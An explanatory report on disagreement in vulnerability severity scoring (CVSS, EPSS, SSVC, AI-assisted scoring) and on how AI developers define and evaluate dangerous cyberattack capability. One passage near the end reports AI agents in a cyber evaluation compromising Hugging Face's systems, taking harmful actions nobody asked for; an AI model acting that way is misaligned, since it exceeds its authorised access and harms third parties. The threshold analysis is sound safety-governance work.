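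The odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the authority published first as when the NVD did, although the effect was weaker for vendors and researchers. This is possibly because some authorities look at the NVD's score before settling on their own. If so, matching scores aren't always independent judgements, and the counts understate the true level of disagreement.

To find out why scores differ, the researchers sent examples to the NVD and six numbering authorities, then discussed them with the group that maintains CVSS. The most common explanations were short descriptions and unequal information, since an authority may have a working exploit or internal documents that NVD analysts never see. But some differences were justified. A company that distributes Linux may switch on a protective feature by default, so it can reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the project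 that wrote the original code.

A flaw in runC, a program that runs isolated packages of software called containers, combines several of these problems. Two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves scored it for the study. The sources differed on two metrics, and the CVSS formula turns their answers into these scores:

| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
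| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

SUSE and Red Hat used one description of the flaw, while the NVD and Canonical used another, and sources that used the same description chose the same value for Attack Complexity. Only the analysts chose High for Privileges Required, because the attack had needed administrator rights inside the container. Red Hat and the analysts reached the same score even though they chose different values for both metrics. All the scores fall in the High band, so databases that published only the severity label would show no disagreement.

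### Inconsistency within the NVD

If each organisation interpreted the rules in its own consistent way, users could correct for the differences, but the NVD's own scores are not consistent enough for that. *The Flaw Within*, a 2023 study by Siqi Zhang, Cai and colleagues, searched the 124,034 NVD entries with version 3 scores for flaws that had similar descriptions but different scores.

The researchers first used BERT, a language model, to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar lists. They then used a clustering program to group the closest descriptions, and divided the groups by type of flaw. Because a single word can change a score, such as "authenticated" instead of "unauthenticated", they used another tool to extract the details that matter for scoring and compared only entries whose details matched. They called a group of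 matching entries inconsistent if the entries did not all have the same score.

They found 1,574 inconsistent groups containing 12,866 entries, about 10% of the dataset. Most entries in a group may be correct and only one out of line, so 12,866 is not a count of wrong scores. The method was 79% accurate on 1,000 entries that the researchers had sorted by hand, so some groups probably contain flaws that really do differ.

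The Privileges Required metric varied most often, in 49.5% of the inconsistent groups. Cross-site request forgery and SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) were the least consistently scored types of flaw. More than 20% of their groups were inconsistent, compared with 4% for HTTP response splitting, an attack on the way web servers format their replies. Scores in inconsistent groups often differed from the group's average by about two points.

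Comparing only entries with identical descriptions avoids the uncertainty about similar wording. Of 2,234 groups of such entries, 528 (24%) contained different scores. In one case, both descriptions involved persuading a user to click on a link, but one entry listed User Interaction as None, which was plainly a scoring error.

In another case, the researchers found that the error was in the descriptions, not the scores. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, had the same one-sentence description but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The original reports described three different flaws, all scored correctly. Somebody had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries.

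Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases by also requiring the same product and the same recorded type of weakness. For flaws in Microsoft products, this reduced the share of groups that the NVD had scored inconsistently from 55% (160 of 291) to 39% (62 of 159). That still leaves a lot of variation that neither the text nor the product explains.

### Severity, likelihood and action

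All these disagreements are between people using the same scale, but organisations can also choose between scales. The alternatives to CVSS measure partly different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security updates between April and July 2024.

| System | What it estimates | Result |
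|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Whether somebody will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Exploitability Index | Whether somebody will exploit the flaw | 0 to 10 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What an organisation should do about the flaw | Track, Track*, Attend or Act |

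FIRST maintains both CVSS and EPSS, a machine-learning model that recalculates its probabilities every day from data such as the flaw's age, its vendor, online discussion and any public attack code. The Exploitability Index in this study is an academic tool that combines a neural network's analysis of the flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product.

SSVC is a decision tree. The study used a version by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which asks four questions:

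1. Is anyone already exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
2. Would an attacker gain total or only partial control of the software?
3. Could an attacker automate the attack?
4. How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

The answers lead to one of the four labels. Track means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, Act means repairing it as soon as possible, and Track* and Attend lie between them. Because the last answer depends on the organisation, the researchers calculated three SSVC results for each flaw, one each for low, medium and high importance.

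Suppose a flaw would give an attacker full control of a program, but nobody has yet worked out a practical attack. CVSS may rate it Critical while EPSS gives it a 1% chance of exploitation. For an organisation that barely uses the program, the SSVC decision may be Track. These results do not contradict each other, and averaging them would lose the information in each.

Koscinski and colleagues found almost no agreement between the scoring systems. They divided the scales into equal bins (four for comparisons with SSVC, ten for the others) and calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of systems. The values ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, hardly better than chance. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was mostly negative. Separating the flaws by type of weakness made little difference.

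Part of this result comes from dividing each scale into ten equal bins. A flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation within a month falls into the lowest tenth of the EPSS scale, although that chance may be high compared with other flaws. The same flaw might score 7.8 under CVSS and fall into the eighth tenth, even if it ranks equally high in both systems.

Rank correlations avoid this problem, and they show some agreement. CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, while most other pairs of systems had little or no correlation. The systems therefore disagree about how to rank flaws, though less than the kappa values suggest.

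### Which flaws to repair first

When Koscinski and colleagues took the top 100 flaws from each of four scoring systems, only five were on all four lists. An organisation that switched systems would start by repairing a largely different set of flaws.

The lists are also less precise than they look, because many flaws tie. A list of the 20 most severe flaws in this set by CVSS score has to include 198, because so many share the score in 20th place. The equivalent SSVC list, assuming high importance, includes 279.

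CVSS and the Exploitability Index each placed more than half of the 600 flaws in their top three bins (for CVSS, a score of 7.0 or higher). A security team that treated all of these as urgent would hardly have prioritized at all. EPSS had the opposite problem, with only four flaws in its top three occupied bins. SSVC with medium importance gave the most manageable result, with 8, 13 and 37 flaws in its top three bins.

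The choice of source can have a similar effect to the choice of scoring system. The security company Wordfence and the NVD disagreed only about User Interaction for CVE-2023-7063, but this gave the flaw different severity levels. Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that US government mandates and payment-card security rules rely on NVD data, so a disputed rating can affect what an organisation must do to comply as well as what it chooses to do first. Neither study followed organisations to see which flaws they repaired or how much time they lost.

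### Which scores picked out exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which the agency has reliable evidence of real attacks. It contained 13 of the 600 Microsoft flaws. CVSS scored 12 of the 13 at 7.0 or higher, but only three at 9.0 or higher. EPSS gave nine of the 13 less than a 10% chance of exploitation and only one a chance between 70% and 80%. It had no score for the other three.

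The SSVC results depended on the assumed importance of the system. All 13 exploited flaws were at the top of the scale when the system's importance was high, eight when it was medium and none when it was low. But the researchers had used the KEV catalogue to answer SSVC's question about exploitation, so these results don't test whether SSVC can predict exploitation.

Koscinski and colleagues correctly conclude that CVSS rated exploited flaws high more consistently than EPSS did. But CVSS also gave 7.0 or more to over half of all the flaws, nearly all of which were absent from the catalogue, and a system that rates most flaws high will tend to rate exploited ones high too. The researchers argue that CVSS should have given all 13 exploited flaws more than 9. This seems mistaken, because the base score doesn't measure whether anyone is attacking a flaw, and attackers may well prefer a moderately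 severe flaw that is easy to use.

The researchers had only 13 exploited flaws on which to test EPSS, so they ran a larger test. For all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue, they looked up the monthly EPSS scores from before CISA listed each flaw.

| Highest EPSS score before listing | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 244 | 19.9% |
| At least 0.7 | 192 | 15.7% |
| At least 0.9 | 102 | 8.3% |
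| No score at all | 275 | 22.4% |

This is a serious limitation for anyone who waits for a high EPSS score before acting, since they would have had no such warning for about 80% of these flaws. The probabilities could still be accurate. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, and an accurate forecast will have given all 50 a low score. Testing the forecast would also require data on the flaws that nobody exploited, to see whether attackers exploited about 5% of all flaws with a score of 0.05. Scores are missing partly because attackers sometimes use a flaw before it has the CVE number that EPSS needs to score it.

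None of this is evidence that attackers are more or less likely to exploit flaws with disputed scores. Koscinski and colleagues compared exploitation with each system's scores, not with how far the systems disagreed, and neither NVD study compared exploitation rates between flaws with disputed and undisputed scores. A disputed score is still a reason to look at the flaw's details.

### NVD scoring in 2026

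The NVD now provides a second severity score for far fewer flaws. Its analysts could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024, even though they processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST responded in April 2026 by limiting full analysis to priority cases. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), these are flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws that affect US federal systems and flaws in software the government has designated as critical.

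All other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. NIST also set aside most of the old backlog. A numbering authority's score is now usually the only official one, so a flaw the authority hasn't scored may have no official score unless somebody asks for one.

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the catalogue gained more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 40,000 in the whole of 2024. Some of the new entries are worthless. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 entries from a single online repository, of which the software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54. The fake entries still reached the NVD, and one had a score of 10.

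A recent drop in measured disagreement may not mean that numbering authorities and the NVD agree more. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper, the share of authorities that typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric fell from 48% in the earlier data to 16% for flaws from February 2025 to March 2026. But this measure counts a flaw that only the authority has scored as agreement, which by itself lowered the earlier share from 73% to 48%. The share therefore falls when the NVD scores fewer flaws, even if the two sides disagree as often as before on the flaws they both score.

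Scoring may also have improved, since missing detail is one of the main causes of disagreement and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But the paper gives no figure for the later period that covers only flaws with two scores, so readers can't tell better scoring from less checking. Flaws with two scores have become scarcer since NIST's change in April 2026, which will make disagreement harder to measure.

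### Automated and AI-assisted scoring

NIST wants to automate more of this work. In August 2026 it asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database, including how to use AI, with responses due in October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Research so far has mostly tested whether AI can reproduce existing scores, and hasn't shown that organisations using AI agree more with one another.

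The largest of these tests, *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), gave six language models descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws, without their CVE numbers so that the models couldn't simply recall the published scores. The table compares the best model on each of six metrics with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

| Metric | Most common answer | Best model |
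|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 89% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 72% |
| User Interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |

GPT-5 was the best model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was best. On Attack Complexity, even GPT-5 barely beat the baseline. The models tended to misjudge the same vulnerabilities, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the errors to descriptions that omit necessary facts or state them unclearly. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but no model can reliably infer a login requirement that the description doesn't mention.

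Other AI errors come from reading too much into a text. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested language models on bug bounty reports. A leading model inferred from one report that an attacker could take over an account, though the reporter had never claimed this, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the same model scored it 4.2, closer to the NVD's score.

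A smaller model's severity score can also be inconsistent with its own metric values. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), models without fine-tuning gave both metric values and a final score, and the score matched the CVSS formula's result for those values in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating the score from the metric values removes this mismatch, but the calculated scores were on average further from the official ones than the scores the models gave directly. Fine-tuning on past examples raised the share of correct severity bands to 69.6%, compared with 65.3% for a much simpler method based on word frequencies.

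All of these accuracy figures depend on whose scores count as correct. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) tests another automated method against NVD scores but acknowledges that those scores may be wrong. It cites a flaw that the NVD scores 8.8 and the security company Snyk scores 5.5. A model trained on one source also learns how that source tends to score. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an existing scoring model for their 2026 paper and tested it on flaws scored by Wordfence, its accuracy on User Interaction was about 40% lower than its developers had reported.

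## What each developer's cyber threshold says

Each AI developer writes its own definition of a dangerous level of hacking ability. Developers have no common set of questions to answer, unlike people assigning a CVSS score, who answer the same eight questions even when they disagree about the score. The developers' definitions differ in what they mention as well as in how high they set the threshold. Amazon's, for example, gives the attacker's level of education, while Google DeepMind's mentions only the harm.

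In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum compared the definitions that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force that January. Anthropic has since changed its policy, and OpenAI has announced changes to its own.

### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic's entry in the Forum's table describes a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks, for instance by discovering chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Eleven days after the Forum published the table, Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists up to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, don't add one.

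Anthropic's main policy no longer has a cyber threshold to compare with a competitor's, though the company has not necessarily stopped considering the risk. It limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

OpenAI defines High and Critical in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It kept using the existing levels in the meantime, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices,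 according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, reuses the definitions in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) calls the earlier framework the "foundation" and uses the newer one to show how its practices fit legal requirements. Tier 2 repeats most of the wording of High, and Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word. A model at Critical therefore also appears to be in the top tier, although the EU's code, as quoted by METR, calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached.

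The Forum's table does not include xAI. METR lists cyber weapons among the malicious uses that xAI's policy covers, and notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. However, xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics, so a model could exceed a figure without any definite consequence. This makes the figures less useful for comparison than they would otherwise be.

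For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the definitions below are those of January 2026.

### The definitions part by part

The two tables split each definition into its parts. "Not given" means that the definition does not specify that part, though the company may address it elsewhere in its framework.

| Threshold | Whose ability increases | Baseline | How much the model does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
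| OpenAI High | Not given | "Existing bottlenecks" | Automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws |
| OpenAI Critical | The model's own | Not given | Everything, in some cases from only a general goal |
| Microsoft High | Attackers of low to medium skill | Not given | Not given; help is enough |
| Microsoft Critical | Low-skilled attackers, or well-resourced experts | Not given | Not given; help is enough |
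| Meta | Not given | What would be possible without the model | Automates intrusions and the exploitation of new flaws; not given for fraud |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled attackers | Public research and tools | Automates the development and use of exploits |
| Google DeepMind | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Either enhances attacks or automates them |

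| Threshold | Target | Harm | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or anything with a useful flaw | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Tighter security, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical | Hardened targets, including critical systems | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
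| Microsoft High | Includes critical infrastructure | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Review and safeguards before release |
| Microsoft Critical | Hardened targets, in the case of experts | Not given | The same, with tighter security |
| Meta | Well-protected company networks, popular secure software, victims of fraud | The compromise, exploitation or fraud itself | An end to development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
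| Amazon | Not given | Not given | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | Not given | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Not given | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | No longer applies |

A missing baseline is one of the more important gaps, because without one readers can't tell whether a model qualifies when free tools already do the same job. OpenAI sets a baseline for biological weapons by measuring a model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Its cyber thresholds have no such date and fall under a general rule that the harm must be impossible with existing tools, with 2021 given only as an example.

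The level of harm differs even between OpenAI's own documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, so its financial figure is at least a hundred times lower. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Their cyber levels share most of their wording, so the difference would matter mainly when someone has to interpret a vague term. For example, a flaw might be "operationally relevant" to an attack that costs $1 billion but not to one that costs $300 billion.

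The word "material" can also mark opposite ends of two developers' scales. Amazon's only cyber threshold requires "material uplift" in finding new, valuable vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. OpenAI places "material technical assistance" with known methods of attack in Tier 1, its lowest tier.

The measures required when a model crosses a threshold may also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and confirm that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to some of the stricter measures only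 if others adopt them too.

In December 2025, METR found that the policies of all seven companies discussed here included conditions for halting a model's release. Five of the policies also included conditions for halting development, but Amazon's and xAI's did not.

OpenAI's halt at Critical also lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After deciding in August 2026 that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI continued the Astra training and evaluations that met its new security requirements and paused many others.

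### "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI and Microsoft

Under Microsoft's definition, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill who want to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. A model can reach High even if the attacker still does much of the work.

OpenAI defines a model as High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, "including by" automatically running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. The definition doesn't refer to the user's skill.

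Suppose a model can coach a moderately skilled attacker through a destructive attack but cannot carry one out itself. That model easily meets Microsoft's High threshold. It could meet OpenAI's only if the words "including by" introduce automation as one example of how to remove a bottleneck, rather than as a requirement. Under that reading, good coaching could count too, because a shortage of skilled people is also a bottleneck.

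*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, takes the stricter reading. It calls the threshold vague and warns that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. OpenAI seems to favour the broader reading. In December 2025, it described High as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The coaching model might meet the second condition. But the first condition is stricter than the framework, which does not require unknown vulnerabilities or well-defended systems.

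Microsoft's and OpenAI's Critical thresholds both refer to "novel" strategies against "hardened targets", but they require different abilities. A model meets Microsoft's threshold if it enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute such a strategy, whereas OpenAI's requires the model to devise and execute the strategy itself, given only a general goal. A model that greatly helps an elite team could therefore be Critical at Microsoft without clearly reaching even High at OpenAI.

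A model can also reach Critical at Microsoft by giving meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker's ability to identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities", and at OpenAI by being able to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. A model that automatically found and exploited serious flaws for anyone who asked could be Critical at Microsoft, because a beginner could use it, but might be only High at OpenAI.

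The table applies the written definitions to four invented models.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Coach a moderately skilled person through a destructive attack | High only if coaching counts as removing a bottleneck | High |
| Find and exploit serious flaws in ordinary systems for anyone who asks | High | Critical, if the flaws count as "major" |
| Help experts devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target | Below Critical; High is uncertain | Critical |
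| Devise and carry out such an attack alone, given only a goal | Critical | Critical, unless available tools can already do it |

In these examples, Microsoft's Critical starts lower than OpenAI's. The first model to reach OpenAI's Critical would probably also be Critical at Microsoft, since a model that can attack alone can also attack on behalf of a beginner. The next model might not be, because under Microsoft's moving baseline it would add little if people could already download an equally capable one. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes no such comparison.

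The order of Microsoft's levels isn't entirely clear either. Its examples for High include discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, which is very difficult, but the "major vulnerabilities" at Critical don't have to be new. A model that helped beginners exploit well-known flaws might therefore be Critical, while one that helped slightly more skilled people find new ones might be only High. Microsoft presumably considers it more dangerous to extend an ability to many more people, but it doesn't explain this in the definition.

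OpenAI has a clearer principle for separating its levels. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new way "with no ready precedent". A beginner exploiting a known flaw would fit High better than Critical, because the kind of attack is familiar even if many more people could now carry it out.

The lower levels don't match either. Microsoft's Low covers models that help gather public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. Medium covers models that make low-skilled attackers better at simple deception, such as phishing, by automating some tasks. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in version 2 because they had played no practical role in its process. A model below High at OpenAI could be at any of Microsoft's four levels, because none of them requires a model to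 carry out a whole attack by itself.

When OpenAI rated Astra, it gave another version of Critical in plain language: a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This version omits the requirement that the exploits cover all severity levels. It also seems to allow occasional human guidance, which the framework's "without human intervention" does not. It is close to OpenAI's December 2025 description of High, which also referred to zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The remaining differences are the number of systems and the amount of human help, and OpenAI gives no figure for either.

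### Meta's outcomes and Google DeepMind's expected harm

Meta starts from three harmful outcomes and, as quoted by METR, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to one of them. The moderate and high levels depend on how much the model helps, and at the critical level Meta will stop development if it can't reduce the risk. A Meta rating therefore depends on both an outcome and a degree of contribution, while OpenAI and Microsoft describe the ability and the level together.

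Meta's first outcome, Cyber 1, is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice. Meta gives the example of a network with every security update installed and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives an example of a "hardened" network. Even with Meta's example, it's unclear where Cyber 1 belongs on OpenAI's scale. A model that can break into such a network is High if the network is only "reasonably hardened", but may be Critical if the network is fully "hardened" and the attack is novel.

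Meta's Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Whether a model meets this definition therefore depends on how fast defenders are. A model that needs three days to find and exploit a flaw achieves the outcome if defenders need a week to find and fix it, but not if better tools let them do so in two days. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not require the model to beat defenders, but it requires exploits of all severity levels, while Meta's covers only critical flaws. A model could therefore satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

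Meta's Cyber 3 outcome is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which don't require a software flaw. A model that was very good at deceiving people but poor at hacking could enable that outcome. Microsoft might rate the same model Medium because it could help with phishing, and OpenAI would probably rate it below High. The companies could therefore give the model very different ratings even if they agreed completely about what it can do.

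Google DeepMind's definition, Cyber uplift level 1, has the least detail. The Frontier Model Forum quotes it as "sufficient uplift" with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harmful event multiplied by its size, added up over all such events, so very different abilities can increase it by the same amount.

Suppose one model helps expert attackers and raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 1% to 3%. This adds $1 billion a year in expected harm (2% of $50 billion). Another model enables beginners to carry out 10,000 more attacks a year, each costing $100,000, which also adds $1 billion. Microsoft could rate both models by whom they help, but the expected harm is the same. Its wording is also unclear about whether "severe scale" refers to a single attack or to the total. If it refers to a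 single attack, only the first model could qualify.

According to the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. Matching this threshold with OpenAI's High would require the list of those abilities, which DeepMind's one-sentence definition doesn't include.

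Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds could also differ in their baselines. Under Google DeepMind's parallel threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harm counts as additional if it exceeds what would be expected in a world without generative AI. If the company applies the same baseline to cyberattacks, a model would qualify even if a competitor's equally capable model were already available. Under Microsoft's moving baseline, the same model might not count as adding any harm.

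### Where the Forum sees agreement

The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless sees an "emerging consensus" around two dangers. A model might significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out attacks from end to end without human intervention. The Forum considers complete automation especially dangerous because a model could attack many targets at once and wouldn't be limited by staffing and working hours as human attackers are.

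The companies agree less on the definitions themselves. Of the six companies in the Forum's table, only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill. Amazon's attacker has roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, which is well above a beginner's. Only OpenAI and Meta mention attacks that a model carries out from end to end, and neither of Microsoft's two upper levels requires automation.

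The companies agree much more broadly on the discovery of new vulnerabilities. Every company in the table except Google DeepMind mentions it, though Microsoft and Anthropic use it only as an example of a dangerous ability. The companies may well share the Forum's other two concerns without having written them into these definitions. A shared concern is a reasonable starting point for a common scale, but it doesn't make ratings comparable yet.

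The Forum also finds that developers pay little attention to highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, such as hacking groups that work for governments. These attackers may need less help from AI, but they can cause the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it explicitly includes experts. The Forum leaves open how to weigh small amounts of help to many beginners against a large amount of help to one attacker. This question arises with the two invented models with equal expected harm, and a common scale would need a way to resolve it.

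Developers also describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining these words, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift that is. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a practice attack with ordinary tools and 15% complete it with a model's help. The success rate has gone up by half, or by five percentage points, and 85% of the beginners still fail. An evaluator couldn't tell from any of the quoted definitions whether this uplift is significant.

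Developers' descriptions of the target's defenses are just as unclear. The Forum reports that developers describe well-defended systems as "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art", and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice. The description can determine a rating, because many attacks that work on a neglected network fail on a well-maintained one. The Forum suggests that the industry may need to agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean.

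The Forum suggests assessing the two main dangers by checking whether a model can do certain tasks "significantly better" than available resources. One of the tasks is to attack a "hardened target" autonomously. Evaluators would still have to interpret both quoted terms, which the Forum wants the industry to define.

### The case for leaving room for judgement

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible across models and contexts while understanding of AI risk is still developing. A precise list of targets could also soon be out of date, because computer security changes quickly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced ability may later become part of routine defence, and that people constantly find new flaws and repair old ones.

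OpenAI has a different reason for not using a fixed pass mark, which is that the tests are only proxies for the ability. OpenAI explains that a poor result on some of them can help rule out a level, but a good result does not prove that the model has reached it. It therefore makes a "holistic judgment", which takes into account how reliable the tests were, before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

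Anthropic's first policy included overly specific rules, and after reviewing its first year under the policy, the company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin to allow for a model's further growth. Anthropic found that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin, so it had relied on observations and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving how they elicited the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

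Thresholds that contain numbers can be ambiguous too. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate at which abilities improve.

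Anthropic also acknowledges drawbacks to the flexibility of its current policy, which asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe instead of meeting a detailed list of requirements. It admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments. When it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, it described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

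These are good reasons to use judgement when weighing test results, but weaker reasons to leave the terms of a threshold undefined. Meta gives an example of a well-protected network, and it can still use judgement about whether a model could break into one. If the example becomes outdated, Meta can revise it, just as FIRST publishes new versions of CVSS. The CVSS survey also suggests that definitions are worth the effort, since raters mostly agreed when the question was clear and they had the relevant facts.

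## How developers turn test results into a declared rating

To rate a model against a threshold, a developer has to choose which attacks to worry about, pick tests that resemble them, set the model up to do its best, score the results and judge whether they meet the threshold's definition. Two developers with identical definitions could make different choices at any of these stages. OpenAI's Astra is a useful example because it was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes most of the process.

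### Choosing the attacks

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, how, and with what result. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, such as a repeat of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through companies worldwide in 2017. Developers then divide the attack into steps and look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold most attackers back, because a model's help matters most there.

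For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It also considered harmful actions that nobody had asked the model to take. OpenAI acknowledged that this had already happened with its other models, when agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers' lists can differ. Meta's, for example, includes large-scale fraud, which requires tests of deception as well as hacking.

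Google DeepMind started from recorded attacks instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They used these and other incident records to put together seven typical attack chains, giving priority to those with the greatest likely harm. They then assessed how much time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs for each stage of a chain, and how hard that stage is to repeat on a large scale.

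They compare this to the way economists measure inflation. Economists track the prices of a basket of goods, and evaluators check how far each new model reduces the effort each attack chain takes. Suppose an expert needs three months to find a usable flaw, a week to break in and a day to copy the data. A model that copies the data instantly saves one day, whereas one that halves the search saves six weeks. The search is the bottleneck, so testing it would be most informative.

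This method ties the tests to what attackers actually do. But the records only include attempts that somebody noticed, made with the AI available at the time. A much more capable model could enable attacks that nobody has tried yet. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this by including expected future attacks in the basket and recommending regular updates.

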